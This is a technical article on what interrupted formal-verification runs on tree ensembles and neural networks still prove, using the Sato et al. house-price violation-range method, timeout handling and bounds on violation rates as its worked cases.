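# Partial results from interrupted verification of learned models

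## What a verification run says and why it may not finish

Formal verification of a learned model means trying to prove that the model's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set, or to find an input for which it does not. A learned model is a function fitted to data. The two kinds that matter here are neural networks and tree ensembles, which sum or average the outputs of many decision trees. Ordinary testing checks a model's outputs on a sample of inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so testing cannot check every input. Verification covers whole sets of inputs at once by analyzing the model's internal arithmetic, but this takes substantial computing time.

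Verification runs often don't finish in the time available. Suppose an engineer runs a verification program on a model for a day. The program has found a few dozen inputs on which the model fails, and it is still running. Nobody knows whether it needs another hour or another month, but the decision whether to deploy the model can't wait. Stopping the run now would leave some facts proved and some questions open, and telling them apart requires careful definitions.

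### Sat, unsat and unknown

*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model...* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a tree ensemble that predicts house prices and must never predict 50,000 or less. Its seven inputs include the size of the living room and the number of bedrooms. The requirement is the *property*, the condition that the output must meet. The *input domain* is the set of inputs for which the property must hold. In the paper, each variable can take any value from its smallest to its largest in the training data, so the domain includes combinations that no real house has, such as the most bedrooms on record with the smallest living room.

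The *solver* is the program that looks for a violation. It takes a formula with three parts: a description of the model M, the negation of the property, and the limits of the domain. For the house prices the question comes to this:

Is there an input x in the domain with M(x) ≤ 50,000?

*Sat*, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, and the solver returns one, called a violating input or counterexample. *Unsat* means that none exists, which proves the property on the whole domain. The names are counterintuitive because the condition being satisfied is the violation, so sat means that the property fails. *Unknown* means that the solver reached no answer.

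A *timeout* is a run, or a single call to the solver, that stopped at its time limit without an answer. Some programs also return "unknown" well before any limit because they have exhausted their method, in which case more time would not change the result. The time limit is part of the problem a program is given. In the yearly contest for verification programs, an "instance" consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

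### What "sound" and "complete" promise

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a verification algorithm *sound* if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. They call it *complete* if it produces one or the other for any network in a finite amount of time. Liu and colleagues define soundness more weakly, requiring only that the property hold whenever the program returns "holds". Such a program can still return "violated" for a property that holds, because it has overestimated the range of outputs the network can produce. From here on, "sound" has the stricter meaning, that every definite answer is true, but anyone judging another person's results should check which meaning the tool's makers used.

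Interval arithmetic is a simple method that is sound and incomplete. It starts from a *box*, a set of inputs given by a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and carries those limits through the model to get limits on the output. If the limits on the predicted price for a box of houses are 62,000 and 900,000, the property holds on that box. If they are 20,000 and 45,000, every house in the box violates it. If they are 31,000 and 700,000, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated limits can be wider than the true range. The true minimum might be 31,000 or 80,000.

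*Branch and bound* splits the undecided box, computes bounds for each piece, and splits again any piece that is still undecided. Bounds tend to tighten as boxes shrink, so with suitable splitting rules the method is complete. Splitting also makes a large difference in practice. At the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and computes bounds but never splits, settled 1,551 of 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting and settled 3,164.

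But a complete verifier may not finish in a practical amount of time. Bollig (2026) shows in his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that the question is decidable for networks built from the common ReLU neuron, which passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. This means that some algorithm always ends with the right answer, but a solver that needs forty years still counts as complete. The alternative is to give up completeness. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs branching that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one replaces the branching with a polynomial-time approximation.

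Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can also give wrong answers. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. One entrant, SobolBox, returns unsat based on sampled outputs, and its developer calls those answers unsound. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of the property can hold or fail depending on the numerical details of execution.

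### Why runs hit the limit

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired an earlier, flawed proof of this in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Their proof shows that the difficulty comes from choosing which neurons are active (their input is positive) and which are inactive. Once that is fixed for every ReLU neuron, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each neuron and exceeds a billion for thirty. The networks of ACAS Xu, a widely used benchmark in which a network issues turn advisories to aircraft, have 300 neurons each and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

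Solvers only have to split on neurons whose case is undecided. Over a small enough box, many neurons receive inputs of only one sign, which settles their case. One of the 2026 benchmarks isolates this effect using a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer settled neurons. The same property then becomes harder to verify, so a run may finish on one network but not on another that behaves identically.

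A simple architecture doesn't guarantee an easy problem either. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed cap, but Sälzer and Lange found that it stays NP-hard with a single layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it is also NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide, with one input between 0 and 1.

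Tree ensembles are also hard to verify. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that a single tree can be verified in linear time, but that verifying an ensemble is NP-complete in general. An input follows one path through each tree, and the solver has to consider these paths in combination. Each extra level of depth can double the number of paths in a tree. A hundred trees of depth 5 have up to 3,200 leaves, according to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), and there are far more combinations of leaves, even after excluding those whose conditions contradict each other.

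When Sato and colleagues checked whether their house-price model could ever predict 10 million or more, the solver took about a second with trees of depth 3, eleven minutes at depth 8 and over fifteen hours at depth 14. Each extra level multiplied the time by roughly 2.7 on average. At depth 15, the solver had not finished when it reached their 24-hour limit. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size. In its tests, random forests, which combine independently trained trees, took about ten times as long to verify as boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the ones before it.

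Proving that no violation exists is also a different job from finding one. A single violating input ends the search, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. An unsat answer has to account for the entire domain. Branch and bound makes the difference visible: in the version that Boetius and colleagues set out, the algorithm stops with "violated" at the first box that lies wholly on the wrong side of the property, and returns "satisfied" only when no open box is left. Complexity theory has the same split. Bournez and colleagues show that asking whether *every* input meets the specification is coNP-complete for their narrow networks, and for problems of that class nobody knows a short certificate that would always do the work a counterexample does for sat. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this form of the question is coNP-hard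 even with one hidden layer and one output. (Measuring what share of the domain violates the property is #P-hard, a class of counting problems believed to be harder still.)

So it is common to be in the engineer's position, with some failures found and no sign of when the run will finish. An exhaustive search can find failures early, but to finish it must prove that there are no others, which takes more computation.

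All of this concerns the worst case, and current tools do far better on most problems. At the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances (1,182 sat and 1,982 unsat) and left about 6 percent of the total without a correct answer, under time limits that averaged 141 seconds. The ACAS Xu properties originally took from seconds to days to check, and some checks never finished. Each property now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

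Longer time limits leave fewer questions unanswered, but some still remain. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, ran the same verifier on six image classifiers to check whether any small change to a given picture could alter its label. With 1,000 seconds allowed for each of 60,000 questions, the verifier timed out on 2,994, or 5 percent. Run one after another, those timeouts would take almost 35 days and produce no answers. Network size alone is a poor guide to whether a particular run will finish. Widening one network raised its timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 percent, but for another pair, trained to withstand larger changes to the picture, the rate was 1.3 percent for both the narrow and the wide version.

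### One call or many

The results available from a stopped run depend on whether it consisted of one solver call or many. The house-price model provides an example of each.

The check against 10 million needed only one solver call, because that call covered the whole domain and returned unsat. It took 20 hours with 320 trees in the ensemble. With 330 trees, it exceeded the 24-hour limit and produced no result for any house.

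The model does violate the floor of 50,000. To find where in the domain the violations lie, Sato and colleagues had their program call the solver repeatedly on different parts of it, 1,097 times with 100 trees and 2,878 times with 180 trees. With 190 trees, the run as a whole hit the 24-hour limit. The calls at 180 trees had averaged 29 seconds, so the stopped run had presumably completed a great many. Each sat or unsat answer from those calls remains true of the part of the domain it covered. Stopping the run loses only the results of the call in progress and the calls not yet made.

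If the property holds and the first solver call covers the whole domain, that call is the entire run, so a timeout leaves no partial results. Dividing the domain into boxes beforehand and calling the solver on each avoids this, because each unsat answer proves the property for that box. A branch-and-bound verifier does much the same inside a single call, discarding boxes as it proves them safe. If it returns only a final verdict, however, the list of safe boxes is lost when the process ends, so it is useful to check before a long run whether the tool can save that list to disk.

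Anyone who has to act on an interrupted run, or judge someone else's report of one, needs to know what is still proved, how they can use it while the rest of the domain stays open, and how the report should describe the proved and open parts.

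## Extracting a violation range, and what an interrupted extraction leaves

A single violating input is of little help to someone who wants to put the house-price model into service. If the model prices one house at 40,000, it probably does the same for a house with a slightly larger basement, and no list of individual houses will cover them all. In 2019, Sato and colleagues at Hitachi presented a method that returns boxes that together contain every violating input in the domain. An *input filter* in front of the model then checks whether each incoming house falls inside a box. If it does, the filter sends the house to separate software, which might apply a simpler pricing rule or reject the request.

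They preferred a filter to retraining because retraining affects the whole model and can introduce new failures while it removes old ones. But the filter prevents all failures only if the boxes cover them all, and the method doesn't establish that until its last solver call.

### How the method encloses failures

The program first translates the trees into a formula. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes an implication, for example "if the living room is under 2,000 square feet and the grade is at least 8, this tree contributes 12,000". The formula for the whole model, F_M, joins all the paths of all the trees and adds that the predicted price is the sum of the contributions. In symbols, the solver's three-part formula is

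F = F_M ∧ ¬φ ∧ ρ

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", φ is the property, and ρ states which part of the domain to search. F_M and φ stay the same throughout the run. Only ρ changes from call to call:

1. The program calls the solver on the whole domain. If the answer is unsat, the property holds and the run is over. If it is sat, the violating input that comes back becomes the starting point of a box, which has no width yet.
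2. The program grows the box. For each variable in turn, it calls the solver on a thin slab against the upper side of the box and then on one against the lower side. If a slab contains a violating input, the box absorbs the slab. Growth ends when a full round of slabs adds nothing.
3. The program divides the box and discards pieces that contain no violating input.
4. The program adds to ρ the condition that the input lies outside the box, as the box was before division, and goes back to step 1. The run ends when the solver answers unsat for everything outside the boxes.

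The program also keeps each slab without violations as a tentative no-violation range, because the box may later grow past it. Suppose a model has two inputs, slabs are 1 unit thick, and the violations form a shape like the Greek letter Γ, with a column on [2,3]×[3,6] and an arm on [3,5]×[5,6]. (The first bracket gives the limits of the first input, and the second bracket those of the second.) Starting from (2,3), the box first grows to [2,3]×[3,4]. The slab to its right contains no violations, so the program records it. The box then grows up the column until it reaches the arm. The slab to its right is now taller and contains violations, so the box expands to include it. The finished box is [2,5]×[3,6], with the recorded no-violation range inside it, below the arm. The box has an area of 9, but violations cover only 5 of it.

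To trim the box, the program cuts it along the sides of the no-violation range. Sato and colleagues assume that inputs just beyond a slab free of violations are probably free of them too. Each cut splits off a piece on the side away from the starting point, and the program uses one solver call to check whether to keep that piece in the output.

The order of the cuts affects how much of the box the program can remove. If it cuts the Γ box first along the top of the no-violation range and then down its left side, it isolates the empty corner under the arm. The solver finds no violation there, so the program removes the corner and the enclosed area falls from 9 to 7. If it cuts down the left side first, both halves contain violations and it can remove neither. A no-violation range in s dimensions has 2s sides, so there are (2s)! possible orders, which is 24 for two inputs and about 87 billion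 for seven. The program tries a few orders at random and keeps the result with the smallest total volume.

### A worked example with two patches

In this example, the domain is [0,10]×[0,10] and slabs are again 1 unit thick. The model fails on two patches, [2,4]×[3,5] (area 4) and [8,9]×[8,9] (area 1), but the engineer doesn't know this. The first call happens to return (3,4).

| Calls | Part of the domain searched | Answer | Result |
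|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole domain | sat | Violating input (3,4) |
| 2–5 | Slabs to the right, left, above and below | sat each time | Box grows to [2,4]×[3,5] |
| 6–9 | The next slab on each side | unsat each time | First box complete |
| 10 | Everything outside the first box | sat | Violating input (8.5,8.5) |
| 11–14 | Slabs to the right, left, above and below | sat each time | Box grows to [7.5,9.5]×[7.5,9.5] |
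| 15–18 | The next slab on each side | unsat each time | Second box complete |
| 19 | Everything outside both boxes | unsat | The boxes cover every violating input |

Neither box has a no-violation range inside it, so step 3 has nothing to do.

After call 9, the box takes up 4 percent of the domain, and the four clean slabs around it, each only one step thick, take up 8 percent. Nothing is known about the remaining 88 percent. A filter built at this point diverts the 4 percent and lets everything else through, including the second patch, which makes up a fifth of the violating area and which the results so far don't reveal.

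The finished filter diverts 8 percent of the domain to catch the 5 percent that violates the property. The excess comes from the second box, three quarters of which meets the property. That box started at 8.5 and grew in whole steps, so it extended past the patch on every side.

The boxes are the same after call 18 as after call 19, the last call. An engineer who stops after call 18 already has a filter that catches every failure, but can't establish that without call 19.

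### What an input filter needs

A filter that lists violation ranges lets every other input reach the model, including undecided ones, so it needs proof that the boxes cover every failure. A filter can instead list the inputs that the run has proved safe and divert the rest. After call 9, this second filter would let through only the four clean slabs and divert 92 percent of the domain, but after call 19 it would divert exactly the same inputs as the first.

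Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a system of the opposite kind for aircraft collision avoidance. The networks were meant to reproduce a large table of advisories in less memory. An earlier study divided a reduced version of the input space into 304,000 boxes and ran a verifier on each to check that the network agreed with the table. Any box that the verifier could not confirm went into a "safety net", a small lookup table that the system consults before the network. An undecided box therefore enlarges the safety net but leaves no inputs uncovered.

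The design added little overhead in that study because the two selected networks agreed with the table about 95 to 96 percent of the time. It also needs a trustworthy answer for every diverted input, which the collision-avoidance table supplies but a house-price service may lack. *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method* (Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the Hitachi group, mentions the same option for models in general, with the model used inside the ranges where its output seems valid and other means used elsewhere.

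A simpler safeguard for the price floor is to run the model and check the price. Sato and colleagues discuss output checks of this kind, called policing functions, but prefer the input filter because it acts before the model runs. After an interrupted extraction, though, the output check has the clear advantage of catching every price of 50,000 or less, even if no one has located the houses that cause it. It can't replace a filter for a property that compares two inputs, such as "a larger living room never lowers the price", because a single output doesn't show whether the model breaks it.

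### What is left at each stage

If the run stops while a box is growing, all finished boxes remain valid. The unfinished box contains at least one violating input, but nothing shows how far the failures extend beyond it. It may also be useless as a filter. After call 3 in the example, the box is a line from (2,4) to (4,4), with no area.

After call 5, the solver has returned five concrete violating inputs, one with each sat answer. The published algorithm uses the last four only to decide whether to extend the box, and doesn't store them. It also discards the clean slabs around a finished box, because it saves a clean slab only if the box later grows past it. A log of the region searched and the answer for every call preserves both the violating inputs and the clean slabs.

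After the first box, ρ excludes the earlier boxes, so an unsat answer in that log covers only the part of a slab outside them. A slab recorded during the growth of the second box may overlap the first box and contain failures there. Anyone who reports a recorded slab as a no-violation range has to subtract the earlier boxes first.

If the run stops during division, the engineer can fall back on the undivided box, which still encloses everything it did before. The program adds the outer pieces to its output list after each round of cuts, but adds the central piece only when the division is finished. If it reaches the time limit before then and prints the list, the list will omit the central piece, which contains the starting point where the program first found a failure. Saving each box to disk before dividing it avoids the problem.

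If the run stops during a search outside the boxes, the boxes are still valid and the rest of the domain remains unresolved, except for any slabs logged as clean.

The final outside search may well be the slowest call of the run, because it has to prove that there are no violations across almost the whole domain. For the house-price model with 250 trees, checking that no price reaches 10 million took 6,966 seconds in a single call over the whole domain. Calls for another property of the same model, most of them over small regions, averaged 69 seconds. The properties differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the average time of past calls is not a reliable basis for predicting how long the last one will take.

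### Two ways to spoil a partial result

Sato and colleagues don't discuss the two problems that follow. Both are inferences from their published pseudocode.

The first arises when a timed-out call goes into the records as "no violation found". The published procedure has two outcomes: it returns a violating input, or it returns "None". Sato and colleagues set a time limit only for the run as a whole, so they had no need of a third. An engineer who adds a limit for each call, so that one hard slab can't hold up everything else, needs to handle "unknown" as well. Simple code checks only whether a violating input came back, and so treats unknown as "None". The damage depends on the stage:

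- During growth, the program records a false no-violation range. If call 4 in the two-patch example times out, the slab on record as clean is the upper half of the first patch, where every input violates the property. A completed outside search would still find the missing half, because it excludes only the box itself.
- During division, the program drops a piece that may contain failures, and no later call looks there again, because the outside search excludes the whole original box. In the Γ example, the piece above the first cut holds four fifths of the violating area. If the check on that piece times out and the program drops it, the run can still end with unsat, and the resulting filter catches only a fifth of the failures. The program is also likely to choose this faulty result, because it keeps the order of cuts that leaves the smallest volume.
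- During the outside search, the program leaves its loop and reports the boxes as complete.

The safe treatment is to give an unknown result its own label. A slab with that label counts as undecided, a piece with that label stays in the violation range, and an outside search that ends in unknown doesn't count as coverage.

The second problem is that the published algorithm divides each box as soon as it has grown, before it looks for the next failure. With seven inputs, a no-violation range has 14 sides, and the program tries 10 orders of cutting, so trimming around one range can take up to 140 solver calls. Those calls make the filter divert fewer good inputs, but they can't find a new patch. If the run then times out, it has spent part of its time limit refining a filter that still misses some failures.

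Postponing the division doesn't reduce coverage, because step 4 excludes the undivided box and the later searches therefore don't depend on the division. The engineer can grow every box, continue until the outside search returns unsat, and then spend the remaining time on trimming. If time runs out during trimming, the filter is wider than it needs to be but still catches every failure.

### The house-price case study

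The 2019 case study used Z3, a general-purpose solver, on a desktop computer. The model was an ensemble of boosted trees built with the XGBoost library. In the basic configuration, it had 100 trees of depth 3. Sato and colleagues checked three properties under their 24-hour limit.

| Property | Result with 100 trees | Solver calls | Time | Timed out from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living room of 7,000 square feet or more means a price of at least 500,000 | Violated, one box | 822 | 1,064 s | 260 trees |
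| The price is above 50,000 | Violated, two boxes | 1,097 | 710 s | 190 trees |
| The price is below 10 million | Holds | 1 | 1.5 s | 330 trees |

The boxes are easy to read. One of the two boxes for the price floor covers houses with living rooms of 7,283 to 7,948 square feet, 7 to 33 bedrooms, very large ground floors and large basements. An engineer can see that these houses are unusual and judge whether anyone will ever ask for a price on one.

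The box for the living-room property shows the overshoot on real data. It starts at 6,977 square feet, although the property doesn't apply to living rooms under 7,000. The extra 23 square feet were part of the last slab, which was about 133 square feet thick. Division then replaced this box with five smaller ones that together have 74 percent of its volume. The program didn't divide the two boxes for the price floor, because it skipped boxes that took up less than 10 percent of the domain. When Sato and colleagues lowered that threshold to 0.1 percent, division reduced the volume to about 33 percent.

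The paper lists the runs that hit the limit only as "timeout". It doesn't report how many boxes the price-floor run with 190 trees had found, or how far the last box had grown.

#### Trading precision for time

Sato and colleagues reran the price-floor check with coarser values for the three settings that control how much work the program does. They widened the slabs from one hundredth of each variable's span to one twentieth, raised the threshold for dividing a box from 10 to 30 percent of the domain, and reduced the number of cutting orders from 10 to 5. The run then finished with 190, 200, 210 and 220 trees, and timed out with 230.

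With 170 trees, solver calls fell from 8,759 to 177, but the total time fell only from about 15 hours to 6. The average call took 122 seconds instead of 6, presumably because a thicker slab is harder to search.

The drawback was a much wider violation range, with the total volume of the boxes rising from 2.47 × 10²⁰ to 7.85 × 10²⁰. The domain has a volume of about 1.5 × 10²¹, calculated from the limits that Kuruma and colleagues list for the same seven variables. If the boxes don't overlap, the fine settings enclose about 16 percent of the domain and the coarse settings about 52 percent. A filter built from the coarse boxes would then divert about half of all possible inputs, but it might divert a far smaller share of real houses, because much of the domain consists of combinations that nobody builds.

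Sato and colleagues recommend starting with settings coarse enough to finish within the available time and then refining them. This also helps protect against interruption, because a coarse run that ends in unsat gives the engineer a filter that catches every failure, even if a finer run later times out. An engineer who starts with fine settings may end up with precise boxes but no proof that they cover every failure.

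The way the search extends a range also trades closeness of fit against the number of calls. Sato and colleagues consider dividing the input space into a mesh and adding one cell at a time. This fits the failures more closely than their own method, but with s inputs, extending a range that is α cells wide by one layer takes 2s·α^(s−1) calls. With seven inputs and a width of 10 cells, that is 14 million calls, compared with 14 for their method. Extending all variables at once needs only one call per layer but encloses many more good inputs.

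Sato and colleagues also describe an exact approach. The program takes a violating input and traces its path through every tree, which gives a region where the model predicts the same price. Combining this region with the property gives a condition that only violating inputs meet. If such a run stopped early, its filter would never divert a good input. They rejected the approach because there are too many regions. Even a hundred trees with only two paths each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of paths.

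#### How far along was the run?

The case study suggests that nobody can tell from the size of the problem whether a stopped run was nearly finished. Deeper trees reliably take longer, as in the 10-million check. The price-floor check took 12 minutes at depth 3 and 15 hours at depth 4, and timed out at depth 5. When Sato and colleagues ran the living-room check at depth 5 without a time limit, it took about 70 hours, so the 24-hour limit would have stopped it about a third of the way through.

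The number of inputs is a much less reliable guide. The living-room check took nine and a half hours with 13 inputs and seven and a half minutes with 14. The number of calls is also erratic. For the price floor, it peaked at 17,887 with 150 trees and then fell, while the total time kept rising. So an engineer whose run has made 5,000 calls can't tell what fraction of the job is done.

According to the 2019 paper, the method is practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5. The journal version, *Formal Verification of a Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2020), also states that whether the method is applicable depends on the number and depth of the trees.

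### The claim about interrupted runs

In one paragraph on interruption, Sato and colleagues say that a stopped program can still output the violation range extracted so far. They acknowledge that this range doesn't include all violating inputs, but consider it useful for seeing where such inputs lie. They also suggest using inputs from the range as additional training data. They ran no experiment on either use.

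Every box contains at least one violating input by construction, so the claim about location needs no experiment. How much the claim helps depends on when the run stops, since after call 3, for example, the box has no area.

The suggestion about training data is an empirical claim, and the paper itself warns that retraining can introduce new failures. Later research has tested retraining on counterexamples. In practice, a violation range also contains inputs that the model handles correctly, so the engineer has to run the model on each sampled input to see whether it fails, and then find the right price for it.

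Later work on tree ensembles has mostly pursued other goals. Kuruma and colleagues made the individual check faster. Their program replaces each tree whose leaf values differ little with an interval from its smallest leaf value to its largest. This can only widen the range of possible prices, so an unsat answer still proves the property. A violating input may be spurious, but running the real model on it shows whether it is. If the program finds only spurious ones, the result is undecided. With 40 of 100 trees replaced, the proof that no price reaches 10 million took 101 seconds, compared with 2,296 for the earlier tool. With 41 replaced, the program found a spurious counterexample after 2 seconds and reached no verdict.

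The program of Kuruma and colleagues stops at its first counterexample and extracts no ranges. It could probably serve inside the extraction loop, since Sato and colleagues point out that growing and dividing work with any verifier, including one for neural networks. But the extraction algorithm expects only two answers, and this program can also return "undecided", which would need to be handled as carefully as a timeout.

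*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* cites the Hitachi method but uses single counterexamples to guide the choice of constraints for retraining a model of earthquake damage. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count failing regions instead of enclosing them. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with constant output. Their tool estimates the number of regions in which changing selected inputs, such as a person's age, can shift the output by more than a set margin. It guarantees the estimate's error and confidence level. They tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

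## Which conclusions survive an early stop

A sound solver's definite answers stay true when the run stops, so conclusions about a single input or a finished region survive. Conclusions about the whole domain usually don't, because they also depend on solver calls that never finished. The main exception is the conclusion that the model violates the property somewhere, which a single sat answer proves by finding a violating input. Proving the model safe takes an unsat answer for every region, so 99 unsat answers in a domain of 100 regions are not enough.

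### Six common claims

| Claim | Survives an early stop? | What the stopped run supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks the property somewhere | Yes | One violating input proves it |
| This box is safe | Yes, if the solver returned unsat for the whole box | The same claim, for that box only |
| The model is safe | No | The model is safe on the boxes with unsat answers |
| The list contains every failure | No | The failures on the list are genuine, and any others lie outside the safe boxes |
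| This is the nearest failure | No | The nearest failure is at most this far away |
| This is the violation rate | No | The rate lies between two limits |

To measure how far an input can change before the model goes wrong, Liu and colleagues use the smallest distance from that input to any violating one. A violating input 0.08 away shows that this distance is at most 0.08. To show that no failure is closer, the solver would have to return unsat for all inputs closer than 0.08.

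An early stop can also leave unproven a claim that something is the smallest or the best of its kind. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of pixels that fix a traffic-sign classifier's answer even if all the other pixels vary freely. The search returns the smallest such set found by the time limit, but if it stopped early, a smaller set might also fix the answer. When a check times out, the program treats it as sat and keeps the pixels in question. This is safe because it can only make the set larger, whereas treating the timeout as unsat could drop a pixel that matters.

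### The safe, violating and undecided shares

The violation rate doesn't survive as a single number, but a stopped run can still limit it from both sides. This requires a record that divides the domain into three parts:

- s is the share of the domain in boxes where the run has proved that every input meets the property.
- v is the share in boxes where it has proved that every input breaks the property.
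- u is the undecided share, which is everything else.

The three shares add up to 1. Let r be the true violation rate. The safe boxes contribute nothing to r, and the violating boxes contribute all of v. The undecided part contributes somewhere between nothing and all of u. Therefore

v ≤ r ≤ v + u

and the upper limit v + u is the same as 1 − s.

Suppose an engineer divides the domain into 100 cells of equal size. When the run stops, it has proved 62 cells safe and 9 violating, and 29 are undecided. The violation rate is at least 9 percent and at most 38 percent. If the resumed run proves 10 more cells safe and 4 more violating, the limits become 13 and 28 percent. As long as the verifier's answers are sound, running it longer cannot widen the range.

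The undecided cells are the ones that the solver found hard, not a random sample of the domain, so the violation rate among decided cells (9 of 71, or about 13 percent) is not a reliable estimate for the whole domain. Many of the undecided cells may lie along the boundary between good and bad inputs. A cell that this boundary crosses is neither wholly safe nor wholly violating, so it stays undecided until the program splits it. Some of the pieces will straddle the boundary too, which is why a small undecided share usually remains even after a long run.

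The shares can measure probability instead of volume, if the engineer knows how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose that 1 percent of the houses that customers submit fall in the nine violating cells and 5 percent fall in the 29 undecided ones. The same run then shows that the model fails on between 1 and 6 percent of customers' houses. The algorithm in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) keeps three sets of boxes of this kind and splits the unknown ones until their total probability falls below a chosen threshold. (Other algorithms also aim to narrow the range as fast as possible.)

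#### Boxes that merely contain a violating input

A box counts toward v only if every input in it breaks the property. A sat answer gives one violating input, and a single point has no volume. The answer doesn't show how much of the rest of the box breaks the property, so the box stays in the undecided share.

The violation ranges that Sato and colleagues extract are boxes of this sort. In the example with two patches, the finished boxes cover 8 percent of the domain, but the violations cover only 5 percent. Using 8 percent as v would lead to the false conclusion that the model fails on at least 8 percent of the domain.

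To move such a box into v, the engineer can replace ¬φ with φ in the solver's formula, so that the solver searches the box for an input that *meets* the property. An unsat answer proves that the whole box violates the property. For the price floor, a step from the exact approach that Sato and colleagues rejected takes less computation. The price is constant in a region around each violating input, so the whole region violates the floor, and its volume counts toward v without another solver call.

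A program's labels may not distinguish the two kinds of box. VERAPAK, a neural network verifier that splits the input domain into boxes, labels a region "unsafe" if it contains at least one violating input (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026, *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*). Suppose six of the nine violating cells in the example are known only to contain at least one such input. Then v is 3 percent, u is 35 percent, and the range runs from 3 to 38 percent. The upper limit hasn't moved, because it depends only on s. Confusing the two kinds of box therefore invalidates only the lower limit, whereas wrongly marking a box as safe invalidates the upper one.

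### What different solvers leave behind

Not every solver produces a three-part record. What remains after an early stop depends on how the solver divides the problem.

| Method | What a stopped run leaves | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Single logical query | No verdict | Whether any part of the domain is safe |
| Splitting on inputs | The shares s, v and u | Which undecided inputs fail |
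| Splitting on neurons | A worst-case margin for the whole domain | What share of the domain is still open |
| Optimization | The worst output found and a bound on the worst possible | How common violations are |
| Search for the largest safe perturbation | An interval around the true radius | Anything about inputs outside that neighborhood |

A solver that stops partway through a single query may already have ruled out many possibilities. Elsaleh and colleagues extended the Marabou verifier to save the combinations of active and inactive neurons that it has ruled out. These can speed up later runs on narrower queries, but they don't answer the original one.

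Splitting on inputs gives the most useful record, because the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. It works best with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, so cutting each input's range in half produces 32 boxes. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 inputs, and the same cut would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes input splitting as inefficient in high dimensions and splitting on neurons as far more efficient.

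Some tools can split on either inputs or neurons. The verifier PyRAT, for example, can split on inputs for smaller problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). An engineer who wants the three shares from such a tool should check which mode it will use before starting the run.

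#### Splitting on neurons

In this method, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and creates two branches, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. For each branch, it computes a lower bound on the *margin*, the amount by which the output satisfies the property. For the price floor, the margin is the predicted price minus 50,000. A positive bound proves the property on that branch, so the verifier closes the branch, while a negative bound leaves it open.

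Suppose a neural network predicts house prices and the verifier's first bound, for the whole domain, is −20,000. The verifier splits on neuron A. The active branch has a bound of 4,000 and closes, while the inactive branch has a bound of −12,000. The verifier then splits the inactive branch on neuron B, gets bounds of −3,000 and −7,000, and reaches the time limit.

As *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, the bound for the whole domain is the smallest of the bounds for its parts. Here it is −7,000, so the run hasn't proved the floor of 50,000, but it has proved that the network never predicts a price below 43,000 for any house in the domain. This result holds despite the early stop because the verifier had already computed a valid bound for every branch, including the open ones.

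The margin improves only when the verifier works on the open branch with the lowest bound. If it had spent another hour closing the branch at −3,000, the guaranteed floor would still be 43,000. The algorithm from Elsaleh and colleagues normally takes the most recently created branch first, but they mention best-first order, which takes the branch with the lowest bound first, as an alternative. Best-first order is the better choice if the run may be stopped early and the margin matters.

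The share of the domain that is still open after an early stop is hard to calculate. In an example from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), closing the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive proves that no input in that branch violates the property. Those inputs form a region with slanted sides rather than a box, and its volume is difficult to find when the network has many input variables. An engineer can easily check whether a particular input belongs to a closed branch by running the network on it and seeing which neurons are active.

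#### Optimization

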